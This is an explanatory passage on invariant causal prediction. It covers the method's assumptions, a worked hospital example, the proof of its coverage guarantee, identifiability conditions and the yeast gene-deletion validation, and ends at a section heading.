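# Invariant causal prediction: its assumptions, when its guarantees hold, and whether they could hold for an agent's goal

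## The idea of invariant causal prediction and what it assumes

Invariant causal prediction is a statistical method for finding the direct causes of a variable using data from several settings. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced it in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). The method looks for the direct causes of the target, Y. The predictors, X, are the measured variables that might be among those causes. An environment, E, is a setting or group of data, such as a country, a decade or a batch of laboratory experiments. The predictors may follow different distributions in different environments.

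The method looks for sets of predictors that relate to the target in the same way in every environment, and it reports only the predictors common to all such sets. Under certain assumptions, the reported set contains only direct causes of the target with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α (0.05, say). This coverage guarantee allows the method to miss some or all of the direct causes.

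### Predicting and explaining

Fever is a good predictor of infection, so ranking patients by body temperature puts most of the sick ones at the top. If the patients take paracetamol, their temperatures fall but their infections remain, and the same rule now places sick people among the healthy. The amount of virus each patient inhaled would be much harder to measure, but paracetamol would not change its relation to the infection.

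Peters and colleagues start from the observation that a causal model's predictions will in general work as well after someone intervenes as before, while a non-causal model's predictions can go badly wrong. A non-causal predictor like the thermometer is fine for forecasting when nobody intervenes. The difference only shows when something changes, so the method needs more than one environment.

### Structural causal models

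A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise. For the infection, three will do:

- dose of virus inhaled: X₁ = ε₁
- severity of the infection: Y = f(X₁, ε_Y)
- body temperature: X₂ = h(Y, ε₂)

The noise terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as immunity or the heating in the room. A variable's mechanism is its equation together with its noise distribution. The equals sign works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. For example, a larger dose makes the infection worse, but cooling the patient does not affect the virus. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the chain dose → severity → temperature.

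Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the current definitions of the standard terms for such pictures. A variable's parents are its direct causes, which have arrows pointing straight at it. Its ancestors also include its indirect causes. If hours spent in crowded rooms determine the dose, those hours are an ancestor of severity but not a parent. A variable's descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through others, so temperature is a descendant of severity.

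An intervention changes a variable's mechanism. A do-intervention replaces the variable's equation with a fixed value, as when a machine holds every patient at exactly 37 degrees regardless of infection. A soft intervention alters the equation or the noise but leaves the variable responsive to its causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, the 2015 preprint of the 2016 paper, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen work with soft interventions that multiply a variable's noise by a factor or add a shift to it. Paracetamol that lowers everyone's temperature by about a degree is a shift. The infection still raises the temperature, but from a lower starting point.

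These equations are causal, and more than a regression, because we also claim that replacing the equation for temperature would leave the equations for dose and severity unchanged.

### From autonomy to the 2016 paper

That claim is much older than the method. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in 1944 under the name "autonomy", a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. He used a car as his example. If you drive a car on a flat, dry road and record its top speed at each throttle pressure, you get a very accurate curve. The curve is good enough for driving, but it fails as soon as the road tilts or part of the engine wears, because it depends on many other relations all holding at once. The laws of friction and thermodynamics that govern the parts have a high degree of autonomy, because they still hold when the rest of the car changes.

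Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to the changes one has in mind. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) likewise notes that a model may be invariant to some changes and not to others, so calling it invariant means little without specifying the changes. Later writers on causal models, including Judea Pearl, use the term "modularity", and Wang and colleagues treat autonomy, invariance and modularity as names for one assumption.

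For seven decades, researchers reasoned from causes to invariance, expecting the relation between an outcome and its causes to stay the same when conditions changed. Bühlmann (2018) writes in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that nobody had considered inferring causes from invariance until the 2016 paper, perhaps because invariance is easy to detect only in large modern data sets. This inference is riskier because relations can also be invariant for other reasons, so the method keeps only the variables that all the invariant sets share. Extensions soon followed, and *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) lists versions for nonlinear models, time series and dynamical systems, and one for learning policies in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and reward.

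### The invariance assumption

In its linear form the assumption is that some list of coefficients γ* exists such that, in every environment e,

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ,

where εᵉ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the predictors whose coefficients are not zero. Call those predictors S*. The constant μ and the coefficients carry no label e, so they too are the same everywhere. The distribution of X is free to be anything at all in each environment, and nobody has to know the distribution of the noise beyond its having mean zero and finite variance. One hospital ward may be full of people who inhaled very little virus and another full of people who inhaled a lot. What has to match between the wards is the slope of severity against dose, the intercept and the scatter around the line.

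Peters and colleagues deliberately state this assumption without the word "cause". They connect it to causation in a separate result, which shows that the parents of Y satisfy the assumption if the data come from a linear structural causal model without cycles and each environment arises from interventions on variables other than Y. The one-line proof is that the equation for Y is the same in every environment because no intervention changes it.

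The relation between Y and an ancestor that is not a parent can differ between environments. If everyone on one ward had worn masks, the same number of hours in crowded rooms would have led to smaller doses and milder infections there, so the relation between hours and severity would differ between the wards, while the relation between dose and severity would not. The parents are also not the only invariant set, meaning a set of predictors given which the target has the same conditional distribution in every environment. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that adding any measured non-descendants of Y to the parents gives another invariant set.

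Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, state the assumption in a more general form that allows nonlinear relationships: Y is independent of E given the parents of Y. For example, once a doctor knows a patient's dose, knowing the ward does not improve the forecast of severity. The general form is needed because a linear test can reject the true parents when the relationship is nonlinear. If severity climbs steeply at low doses and then levels off, a line fitted to the lightly exposed ward is steeper than one fitted to the heavily exposed ward, even though dose affects severity in the same way in both. Heinze-Deml and colleagues warn that the linear method may then lose its guarantee.

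Even the general form can compare the wards only at doses that occur on both, so it cannot compare them if they share no dose. As Patel notes, invariance is meaningful only where the environments overlap.

### The list of assumptions

*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) splits invariance given the parents into three requirements: the function is the same in every environment, the noise distribution is the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the parents. There are five assumptions in total if we state them as things a researcher would have to believe about the world and include the statistical test.

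- No environment changes the target's mechanism.
- The target does not cause the environment, either directly or through its descendants.
- No unmeasured variable is a common cause of the target and its measured causes.
- The target does not feed back into its own causes.
- The statistical test rejects a set that really is invariant with probability no greater than α.

Invariant causal prediction depends mostly on the assumption that the target's mechanism stays the same across environments. A ward that had vaccinated its patients would violate this assumption, because the same dose of pathogen would produce a milder infection. Peters and colleagues think researchers can often check whether an intervention acted directly on the target, which seems right for designed experiments. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about assuming autonomy in real systems, meaning that intervening on one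 mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Giving a treatment may change how patients behave or report their symptoms, which would unintentionally change the equation for the outcome.

A true cause can fail the test of invariance if the environment is an effect of the target, and this mistake is easy to make. Suppose the target is severity of illness, and infected people are split into those in hospital and those at home. Severity affects who is in hospital, so at any given infectious dose the hospital group is sicker, and dose fails the test although it is the true cause. Heinze-Deml and colleagues rule this out by defining an environmental variable as neither a descendant nor a parent of the target, Y. Timing is often enough to exclude a descendant, because something fixed before the target took its value cannot be an effect of it.

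Suppose that old people tend to live in care homes, where they inhale more virus, and that they also fall more seriously ill from the same dose. If nobody recorded age, it becomes part of the noise in the severity equation, and that noise is no longer independent of dose. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) states that such hidden variables break the invariance that the error guarantee depends on. Causal sufficiency, the textbook term for the absence of unmeasured common causes, is usually required of all the measured variables, but the method needs somewhat less. An unmeasured cause of Y is harmless if it is unrelated to the measured causes and has the same distribution in every environment, because it then counts as noise.

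Feedback causes the same problem. If the worst cases go to a crowded ward and inhale more virus there, severity affects its own cause, dose, which then depends on the noise in severity. Peters and colleagues can allow for some loops among the predictors, but none that pass through Y, and they leave the general question of feedback open.

The test is the only item on the list that concerns the statistician's tools, and its requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out that, for the general form, no known non-trivial test keeps its error rate below the chosen level in all cases, even with unlimited data. Patel tried two natural designs that should have wrongly rejected an invariant set 5 percent of the time, but one did so in 49.3 percent of trials and the other in every trial.

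Violating an assumption does not always lead to a false answer. If no set of predictors passes the invariance test, the method reports nothing, so it names no false cause. It can name a false cause when the set of true parents fails the test and another set passes.

### Environments that differ enough

Bühlmann lists two conditions on the environment, that it does not act directly on Y and that it does not change the mechanism between X and Y. He lists separately, as an aim, that it should ideally change the distribution of X. The guarantee needs the two conditions, while the aim affects power, the chance that a test rejects a set that is not invariant, and so whether the method finds anything. With a single environment, every set passes trivially, even the set with no predictors, so the method returns nothing. When the environments disturb too few of the relevant mechanisms, the method may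 leave out true parents, which is why *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the result as conservative.

Patel sets out two requirements for how the environments must differ, either of which can fail separately. Some environment must disturb the path from severity to temperature, as the paracetamol does, to show that temperature is only an effect, and some environment must shift the doses to show that dose belongs in the set. If both requirements are met and the target's mechanism is unchanged, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the target's parents and none of its descendants, so the variables common to all of them are the parents. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that setting each variable other than Y, one at a time, to a value different from its usual average is sufficient to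 reveal every parent. In some graphs, a single intervention on one well-placed parent is enough.

A real shift can go undetected if its effects cancel. For example, a parent might raise the target directly and lower it by the same amount through another route. Faithfulness is the assumption that such exact cancellations do not happen. They are rare in a precise mathematical sense, but Wang and colleagues point out that models with near-cancellations can make up a substantial share of the possible models, and that a near-cancellation can look much like an exact one in a finite sample. Finding the parents depends on faithfulness, though the coverage guarantee does not.

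### When the thing to explain is a goal

So far the target has been a variable in the data set, but an agent's goal is not in the data. An observer can record which way an animal turned or which button a program pressed, and what was in front of it at the time, but has to infer the goal.

Haavelmo described a related problem with consumers. If a consumer has a fixed schedule of how much to buy at each price, a record of prices and purchases traces it out. But a price change and the purchase that follows might change how the consumer sees things, leaving them with a new schedule. The record then lies on no fixed curve, because the change that was supposed to reveal the schedule has altered it. Which of the five assumptions could hold for a goal, and what would someone have to measure as the target for that question to make sense?

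## A three-variable model worked by hand: the tests, the intersection and the guarantee

With a few numbers added, the chain dose → severity → temperature is simple enough to run the method on by hand. Measure each variable as a deviation from its average, so that the intercepts drop out, and let

- dose: X₁ = ε₁
- severity: Y = 2X₁ + ε_Y
- recorded temperature: X₂ = Y + ε₂

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. The equation for severity stays the same throughout and there are no unmeasured common causes, so the assumptions about the world hold by construction.

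The environments are two hospital wards. Ward 1 follows the equations as they stand. In ward 2, the doses have a variance of 4 instead of 1. A researcher has every patient's dose, severity, temperature and ward, but does not know the equations. Two predictors give four candidate sets: the empty set ∅, {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}.

### Four regressions in each ward

For each set, we regress severity on the set's variables separately in each ward, then compare the coefficients and the variance of the residuals (the part of Y that the regression leaves unexplained) between wards. We assume for now that the data are unlimited, so the figures are exact.

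With no predictors, the residual is Y itself. Its variance is 2² × 1 + 1 = 5 in ward 1 and 2² × 4 + 1 = 17 in ward 2, so the empty set fails.

With dose as the predictor, the slope is 2 and the residual is ε_Y, with variance 1, in both wards. {X₁} passes.

The slope for predicting severity from temperature is the covariance of Y and X₂ divided by the variance of X₂. Since X₂ is Y plus independent noise, the covariance equals the variance of Y, and the slope is 5/6 ≈ 0.83 in ward 1 and 17/18 ≈ 0.94 in ward 2. The thermometer's noise matters less where severity varies more, so a high reading is better evidence of severe illness in ward 2. Because the slopes differ, {X₂} fails the test, even though temperature predicts severity slightly better than dose does in both wards.

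With both predictors, dose accounts for 2X₁, and temperature helps estimate the remaining ε_Y because X₂ − 2X₁ = ε_Y + ε₂. The two noises have equal variance, so the best guess at ε_Y is half their sum. The prediction is therefore 2X₁ + ½(X₂ − 2X₁) = X₁ + ½X₂, with residual variance ½. This result doesn't depend on the variance of the doses, so it is the same in both wards and {X₁, X₂} passes.

| Predictors | Coefficients, ward 1 | Coefficients, ward 2 | Residual variance, ward 1 | Residual variance, ward 2 | Passes? |
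|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | none | 5 | 17 | no |
| {X₁} | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| {X₂} | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 | no |
| {X₁, X₂} | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The sets that pass are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}. They share only X₁, so the method correctly returns dose. The coefficients 1 and 0.5 are stable across the wards, but neither is a causal effect, since one more unit of dose raises severity by 2 and warming a patient does not change severity.

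### Disturbing the thermometers

If ward 2 also has worse thermometers, so that the variance of ε₂ there is 4, its temperature readings are less informative about ε_Y. The best guess of ε_Y is then a fifth of X₂ − 2X₁ instead of a half. The regression on both predictors is X₁ + 0.5X₂ with residual variance 0.5 in ward 1, but 1.6X₁ + 0.2X₂ with residual variance 0.8 in ward 2, so {X₁, X₂} now fails. {X₂} also fails because its residual variance rises from 0.83 to 3.24, although its slopes are close (0.83 and 0.81). Only {X₁} passes, so the method again reports dose.

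In the final case, the thermometers are still bad, but the doses in ward 2 have a variance of 1 again. Severity now has variance 5 in both wards, so the empty set passes. {X₁} passes as before, and both sets containing temperature fail. The intersection of ∅ and {X₁} is empty, so the method reports no causes. Dose still causes severity, but the data give no reason to include it because the empty set already passes.

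| What differs in ward 2 | Sets that pass | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| doses | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | {X₁} |
| doses and thermometers | {X₁} | {X₁} |
| thermometers | ∅, {X₁} | nothing |

*Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) proves general rules that these results follow, for linear and nonlinear models with any causal graph. The rules cover sets whose invariance follows from the graph. Unless effects happen to cancel, these are all the invariant sets. If an environment acts directly on a parent of Y, every such set contains that parent. If an environment acts directly on a child of Y, no such set contains the child or any of its descendants. The empty set is invariant exactly when no environment acts on an ancestor of Y.

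Someone who only wanted forecasts might prefer {X₁, X₂} when the wards differ only in dose, since adding X₂ halves the residual variance. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) studies a method that seeks the largest invariant set instead of the intersection. That set consists of the parents of Y, any children that the environments leave undisturbed, and the parents of those children. Its predictions stay valid as long as future environments disturb only the variables that past ones did. In the hospital, the rule X₁ + ½X₂, learned from wards that differ only in dose, would have an error variance of 1.25 in a ward with bad thermometers, worse than the 1 from using dose alone.

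### The null hypothesis and the procedure

For a set S, the null hypothesis H₀,S is the linear invariance assumption applied to S. It holds if Yᵉ = Xᵉγ + εᵉ in every environment, with the same coefficients γ throughout, zero outside S, and with noise that has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the predictors in S. If any γ works, it is the one from an ordinary least-squares regression of Y on S, so the two regressions per set above were enough, with no search over values of γ.

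The procedure of Peters and colleagues has two steps:

1. For every subset S of the predictors, test H₀,S at level α.
2. Report Ŝ, the intersection of all the sets that the test did not reject.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra predictor, from 4 with two predictors to 1,024 with ten and over a billion with thirty. The search can stop if the empty set passes, because the intersection will then be empty whichever other sets pass. It can also stop once the accepted sets have no predictor in common. These shortcuts save time only when the final intersection is empty.

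For longer lists of predictors, researchers usually screen first, keeping a handful of variables that predict Y well in the pooled data. By default, the R package *InvariantCausalPrediction* (Meinshausen, 2016) tests all subsets if there are at most eight predictors. If there are more, it first selects candidates by boosting, a regression technique that builds a prediction in small steps. Screening weakens the overall guarantee because it can drop a true parent. If it keeps all the true parents with probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee is 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α.

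### Two tests

With real data the regressions in two wards never agree exactly, so a test is needed to determine whether they differ by more than chance. Peters and colleagues offer two tests. Both check that the coefficients and the residual variance are the same in every environment, which is slightly weaker than H₀,S because it doesn't compare the full shape of the residuals' distribution. Every invariant set meets this weaker condition, so the weakening cannot cause false rejections, but it can reduce power. Suppose ward 2 multiplied each dose by a random factor whose square averages 1. The distribution of severity would change shape but keep its variance, so the empty set would meet the weaker condition while violating H₀,S.

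One test builds on work by the economist Gregory Chow from 1960 and asks whether a regression from the other environments predicts this one as well as it should. For a set S and an environment e with nₑ observations, fit the regression on all the data outside e, use it to predict Y inside e, and collect the prediction errors in a vector D. The test statistic is

DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂² nₑ),

where σ̂² is the residual variance outside e and the matrix Σ allows for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. If S is invariant and the noise is Gaussian, the statistic follows an F distribution with nₑ and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where n₋ₑ counts the observations outside e and |S| the predictors in S. The test rejects S if the p-value in any environment is below α divided by the number of environments.

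The other test is faster but only approximate. It fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. The p-value for S is twice the smaller of the two tests' p-values, after a correction for the number of environments. The method does not account for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, but it extends easily to nonlinear and logistic regression.

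How much the choice of test matters depends on the model. When the wards differ only in dose, a regression on X₂ fitted in ward 1 should leave errors with variance 0.83 in that ward and 1.17 in ward 2, a difference of 40 percent. If the wards are equally large, the pooled regression has a slope of about 0.92, between the slopes for the two wards, and its residual variances are 0.88 in ward 1 and 0.96 in ward 2, a difference of less than 10 percent. By a rough calculation, an 80 percent chance of rejecting {X₂} at α = 0.05 takes about 300 patients per ward with the prediction test and about 5,000 with the pooled test. Peters and colleagues got very similar results from the two tests in their simulations, so a gap this wide is probably unusual.

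If the test fails to reject {X₂}, the accepted sets are {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}. Their intersection is empty, so the researcher fails to identify dose as a cause but does not wrongly identify temperature as one.

### Why the guarantee holds

Write S* for the set of true parents. The proof takes three lines.

1. If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection, so Ŝ ⊆ S*.
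2. Therefore P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test does not reject S*).
3. S* is invariant, so the test rejects it with probability at most α, and P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The claim in line 3 that S* is invariant depends on all the assumptions about the world, such as the absence of interventions on the target. The α comes from the assumption about the test.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of subsets, because the method can report a false cause only if it rejects S*, and that is a single test. With ten predictors the method runs 1,024 tests. Anyone running that many tests at the 5 percent level would normally expect dozens of false alarms and tighten the threshold to compensate. That isn't necessary here, because the other errors can't produce a false cause. Accepting a set that is not invariant adds another set to the intersection, which can only shrink the result. Rejecting an invariant set other than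 S* can enlarge the result, but never beyond S*, as long as S* is accepted.

Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, make the same point in terms of individual variables. The method reports temperature only if the test rejects both sets that omit it, ∅ and {X₁}. So the p-value for the hypothesis "temperature is not a parent" is the larger of the p-values for those two sets. In general, it is the largest p-value among all the sets that omit the variable, and Li and Goeman prove that comparing it directly with α gives exactly the original method. S* omits every variable that is not a parent, so even with a hundred false candidates, reporting any of them would require the test to reject S*.

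Gamella and Heinze-Deml run the whole procedure over T rounds, using the accepted sets from each experiment to choose which variable to disturb in the next. Because this tests S* again in every round, they run each round at level α/T.

Peters and colleagues tested the guarantee on randomly generated linear models in 100 settings, with 1,000 data sets per setting. Their method wrongly identified a variable as a parent in at most about 5 percent of data sets, consistent with the guarantee, while every competing method had an error rate of 40 percent or more in some settings. Their method was the best at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 settings, while LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54.

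Occasionally the test rejects every set. Peters and colleagues then report the empty set, while Li and Goeman report all the predictors, reasoning that only an accepted set can rule a variable out. The guarantee holds under either convention, because S* is among the rejected sets and line 3 already allows for that. In practice, though, neither answer should be trusted much, because if the assumptions hold, the test rejects every set with probability at most α. Such a result is better read as a sign that one of the assumptions has failed.

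### Intervals for the coefficients

The accepted sets also give confidence intervals for the size of each effect. For each accepted set, the researcher computes an ordinary 1 − α confidence region for its regression coefficients from the pooled data, with zeros for the predictors outside the set, and then takes the union of these regions. The union can exclude the true coefficients only if the test rejects S* or the region for S* excludes them. Each of these events has probability at most α, so the union contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α. Setting α to 0.025 gives 95 percent intervals.

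In the ward example with different doses, {X₁} gives coefficients of 2 for dose and 0 for temperature, and {X₁, X₂} gives 1 and 0.5. Both pairs remain in the union however many patients the researcher adds, so the interval for dose runs from about 1 to about 2, and the interval for temperature from about 0 to about 0.5. Disturbing the thermometers as well leaves the list of causes unchanged but eliminates {X₁, X₂}. The intervals then shrink toward 2 and 0 with more patients, which shows the researcher how strong the cause is.

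### What the guarantee leaves out

Because the guarantee limits only false causes, a procedure that never reported a cause would satisfy it. The method can miss many true causes even with well-designed environments. Li and Goeman simulated a target with eight parents among ten predictors. They used one undisturbed environment and ten others, each shifting the average of a different predictor, with 50 observations in every environment. With unlimited data, the method would find all eight parents in this design. It found 1.37 of them on average at α = 0.05 with the weakest shifts they tried.

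Part of the loss comes from reducing all the accepted sets to their intersection. If the accepted sets were {A} and {B}, the method would report no parents. But unless the test has wrongly rejected S*, one of these sets is S*, so at least one of A and B is a parent. Li and Goeman turn this into a general bound. For any group of variables R, the bound is the smallest number of members of R that appear in any accepted set. With probability at least 1 − α, every group contains at least as many parents as its bound, so a researcher can choose R after seeing the data. In the simulation with eight parents, the bound for all ten predictors averaged 3.24. The bound does not identify which variables in R are parents, but it needs no further assumptions and keeps everything the original method reports, so there seems to be little reason not to compute it.

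### When the method finds every parent

With unlimited data and a perfect test, what the method finds depends only on the causal graph and on where the environments act. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, give the exact rule, assuming faithfulness and no unmeasured common causes. The method reports a parent of Y if an environment acts on it directly, or if it is a direct cause of some ancestor of Y that an environment acts on. It reports no others. In symbols, with PA, CH and AN for parents, children and ancestors, and E as a variable with arrows into whatever the environments disturb,

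Ŝ = PA(Y) ∩ (CH(E) ∪ PA(AN(Y) ∩ CH(E))).

Suppose again that age affects both dose and severity, but now the researcher has recorded age. If the environment disturbs only dose, the method identifies both parents of severity. It identifies dose because the environment acts on it, and age because it is a direct cause of dose. A high dose in a ward where most doses are low suggests an old patient, while the same dose in a ward where high doses are common is much weaker evidence that the patient is old. So {dose} fails the invariance test unless age is added. If the environment disturbs only age, the method identifies only age, because {age} is already invariant without dose.

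The rule can also miss a parent because the researcher measured one more variable. Suppose hours in crowded rooms determine the dose, apart from some noise, and the wards differ only in how much those hours vary. If nobody recorded the hours, the wards simply differ in dose, and the method returns dose. If the researcher did record them, {hours} passes as well as {dose}, because with X₁ = hours + ε₁, severity has slope 2 on hours and residual variance 5 in both wards. The two sets have no variable in common, so the method returns nothing, although the bound of Li and Goeman still shows that hours or dose is a parent.

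Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues, which covers experiments that fix each predictor in turn, also covers experiments that rescale or shift each predictor's noise in turn. A single second environment is also enough if it rescales or shifts the noise of all the predictors at once, by independent random amounts. In that case, the coefficients linking the predictors to one another may change too.

In the proof for fixed values, suppose a set passes although it lacks a parent. Its residual then contains leftover multiples of some predictors. Pick one of these predictors that does not affect any of the others, and consider the experiment that fixed it. Fixing it changes its average contribution to the residual but leaves the rest of the residual unchanged, so the average residual differs between environments and the set should have failed.

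Under Theorem 3, a single intervention is enough in some graphs. It must act on a parent that affects no other parent and that every other parent affects directly. Dose is such a parent in the example with age. The result holds with probability one if the model's coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution, which rules out exact cancellation.

The fixed values in Theorem 2 have to differ from the variables' usual averages, as a counterexample from the same paper shows. Let Y = A + B + ε_Y, with A = ε_A and B = −A + ε_B, where the noise terms have mean zero and variance 1. A raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through B. Without intervention, the two effects cancel and Y = ε_B + ε_Y. If an experimenter fixes A at 0, then B = ε_B and again Y = ε_B + ε_Y. If the experimenter fixes B at 0 instead, Y = ε_A + ε_Y, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore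 passes, and the method identifies neither parent, although the experimenter has intervened on both.

Both variables average zero without intervention. Fixing B at 1 instead of zero would have raised the average of Y to 1, and the empty set would have failed. The empty set would also have failed if the model had used B = −½A + ε_B, because the variance of Y would then be 2.25 without intervention and 2 in each experiment. The example depends on an exact cancellation, which faithfulness excludes.

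Patel gives exact forms for the two conditions under which the invariant sets are those with every parent of Y and no descendant:

- *Parent activation*: for every set that lacks a parent, the distribution of Y given that set differs between some two environments.
- *Descendant activation*: the same is true of every set that contains a descendant of Y.

The three experiments on the wards show that either condition can hold without the other. When only the doses differ, parent activation holds but descendant activation fails, because {X₁, X₂}, which includes temperature, passes the invariance test. When only the thermometers differ, descendant activation holds but parent activation fails, because the empty set passes. When both differ, both conditions hold and {X₁} is the only invariant set.

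Half of the proof is that adding non-descendants to the parents preserves invariance, because they carry no further information about Y once its parents are known. The other half is immediate, because the two conditions amount to assuming that all the remaining sets fail. Patel acknowledges that the conditions are not derived from anything weaker about the graph. The theorem is therefore more useful for diagnosing failures than for planning experiments, for which the rule of Mogensen and colleagues is more informative. The simpler requirement that Patel suggests for securing parent activation is too weak. It is that some environment shifts each parent, given the others, without the effect on Y cancelling. In the wards with recorded hours, the doses and severity both shift, but {hours} still passes.

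Parent activation is the condition that matters for the method itself. If every invariant set contains all the parents, and the set of parents is itself invariant, then the intersection is exactly the set of parents, even if some invariant sets also contain descendants. The method therefore found dose even though no one had intervened on the thermometers.

Patel's simulations are small but fit this account. In eight random models with eight predictors and three parents each, the test accepted between 92 and 100 percent of the sets formed by adding a non-descendant to the parents. In another experiment, Patel weakened parent activation and then removed it. The overlap between the reported set and the true parents, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03, mostly because the method reported almost nothing rather than wrong variables. A researcher with real data cannot fully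 check parent activation, because it partly requires that effects do not cancel. An empty report could therefore mean that the target has no measured causes, that the environments did not disturb the right variables, or that the sample was too small.

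## Yeast gene deletions: experiments known to leave the target alone

In the hospital example, the equation for severity stayed the same in both wards because we wrote the model that way. With real data, a researcher needs some reason to believe that the target's equation stays the same. Peters and colleagues had an unusually good reason when they used a data set on baker's yeast that Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014. It records the activity of 6,170 genes, measured by the amount of messenger RNA each produces, in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lack a different gene.

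The target is the activity of one gene, and the predictors are the activities of all the others. The experimenters know which gene they deleted from each strain, so someone looking for the causes of gene 4710's activity can leave out the strain that lacks that gene. None of the remaining deletions was aimed at the target. The target also cannot have caused the environment, because the experimenters chose each deletion before measuring anything.

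For example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies much more across the deletion strains than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set fails the invariance test. The distribution of YMR321C's activity given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, does not differ significantly between the two groups, so {YPL273W} passes. If every other set that passes also contains YPL273W, the method reports YPL273W as a cause of YMR321C's activity. Researchers can then check the claim by deleting YPL273W and measuring YMR321C's activity.

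### From 6,170 genes to eight claims

Peters and colleagues treated ordinary yeast as one environment and the pooled deletion strains as the other. To keep the deletion that checks a claim out of the data that produced it, they split the deleted genes into three equal blocks. For each target they ran the method three times, each time leaving out one block and using the other two, or about 986 deletions.

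Testing every subset of 6,169 predictors is impossible, so boosting first selected ten candidates for each target. The method then tested only the 176 sets containing at most three of them. Peters and colleagues kept only results with a single cause, because checking a claim about several causes would mean deleting several genes at once.

The coverage guarantee applies to one target at a time, so errors can add up over thousands of targets. To keep the chance of any false cause below 1 percent, the analysis divided α = 0.01 by 1,479, the number of deleted genes, to get a level of about 0.000007. Dividing by the number of targets would have been stricter. At such a low level, the test rejects a set only when the evidence against it is very strong, so even a set with a p-value of 0.001 counts as invariant.

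That is a problem if the assumptions fail for some target, because sets that fit badly may still pass. Peters and colleagues therefore made no claim about a target unless its best-fitting set had a p-value above 0.1. If the assumptions hold and the set of true parents is among those tested, that set's p-value exceeds 0.1 at least 90 percent of the time, so this goodness-of-fit cutoff reduces power only slightly.

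A claim counted as confirmed if deleting the supposed cause moved the target's activity into the top or bottom 1 percent of its distribution in ordinary yeast. The deleted gene's own measured activity also had to be that extreme, which ruled out 38 of the deletions. About 9.2 percent of all pairs meet this standard, so a random guess is right about that often.

The held-out deletions could test eight of the method's claims, and they confirmed six. If the pairs were independent, guessing would get at least six right about once in 70,000 tries. For comparison, Peters and colleagues took the eight top-ranked pairs from each of several rival methods. Two methods that estimate a causal graph got two right each. Ranking pairs by correlation got one right with data from ordinary yeast alone and two with all the data. None of the rivals clearly beat guessing, which gets two or fewer right at least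 95 percent of the time.

Eight claims is a small number, and the success rate varied considerably with the settings. The other settings included screening with the Lasso, another regression technique that keeps only a few predictors, and using the slower prediction test on subsamples of the data.

| Screening | Test | Goodness-of-fit cutoff | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| boosting | pooled | 0.1 | 6 of 8 |
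| boosting | pooled | 0.01 | 9 of 21 |
| Lasso | pooled | 0.1 | 5 of 8 |
| Lasso | pooled | 0.01 | 8 of 17 |
| boosting | prediction | 0.1 | 3 of 4 |
| boosting | prediction | 0.01 | 6 of 7 |
| Lasso | prediction | 0.1 | 1 of 1 |
| Lasso | prediction | 0.01 | 3 of 4 |

Every row is well above 9.2 percent. But with boosting and the pooled test, loosening the cutoff added 13 claims, and only three of them were confirmed. Much of the protection against false claims came from the cutoff, although the guarantee doesn't need it when the assumptions hold.

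### Why two of the eight failed

The method was supposed to have a 99 percent chance of making no false claims, but two of its eight claims failed the check. Unless this was bad luck, either an assumption was false or the check was wrong.

The check can miss real effects, because each deletion strain was measured only once, so noise can hide an effect, and a modest effect may not reach the extreme 1 percent. It can also be too lenient, because the guarantee is about the target's parents, while a deletion can confirm only that a gene is an ancestor. As *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* points out, a change in one variable after an intervention on another may have come through intermediate variables.

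Peters and colleagues list other possible reasons: chance, nonlinear relationships, unmeasured causes and trouble with the experiments. The significance level limits how often chance is responsible. They argue that nonlinearity and unmeasured causes would mostly lead the test to reject every set, and the method then makes no claim. They could not check whether a deletion had also changed other parts of the gene network.

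Such off-target effects matter because experimenters may know which gene they meant to delete without knowing everything the deletion did. If deleting one gene also damages the target's own control region, the target's mechanism has changed in that strain, even though the records list only the deleted gene.

Screening can have a similar effect if boosting leaves a gene that is a true parent of the target out of the ten candidates. The gene's influence then becomes part of the target's noise. In the strain that lacks this gene, that noise changes, just as if someone had intervened on the target.

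Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, note that pooling the deletions makes the method more robust to interventions that affect many genes, but somewhat less powerful. One strain in which the target's mechanism changed is only one of about 986 samples, so it has little influence on the test unless its value is very extreme.

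### When an environment changes the target's mechanism

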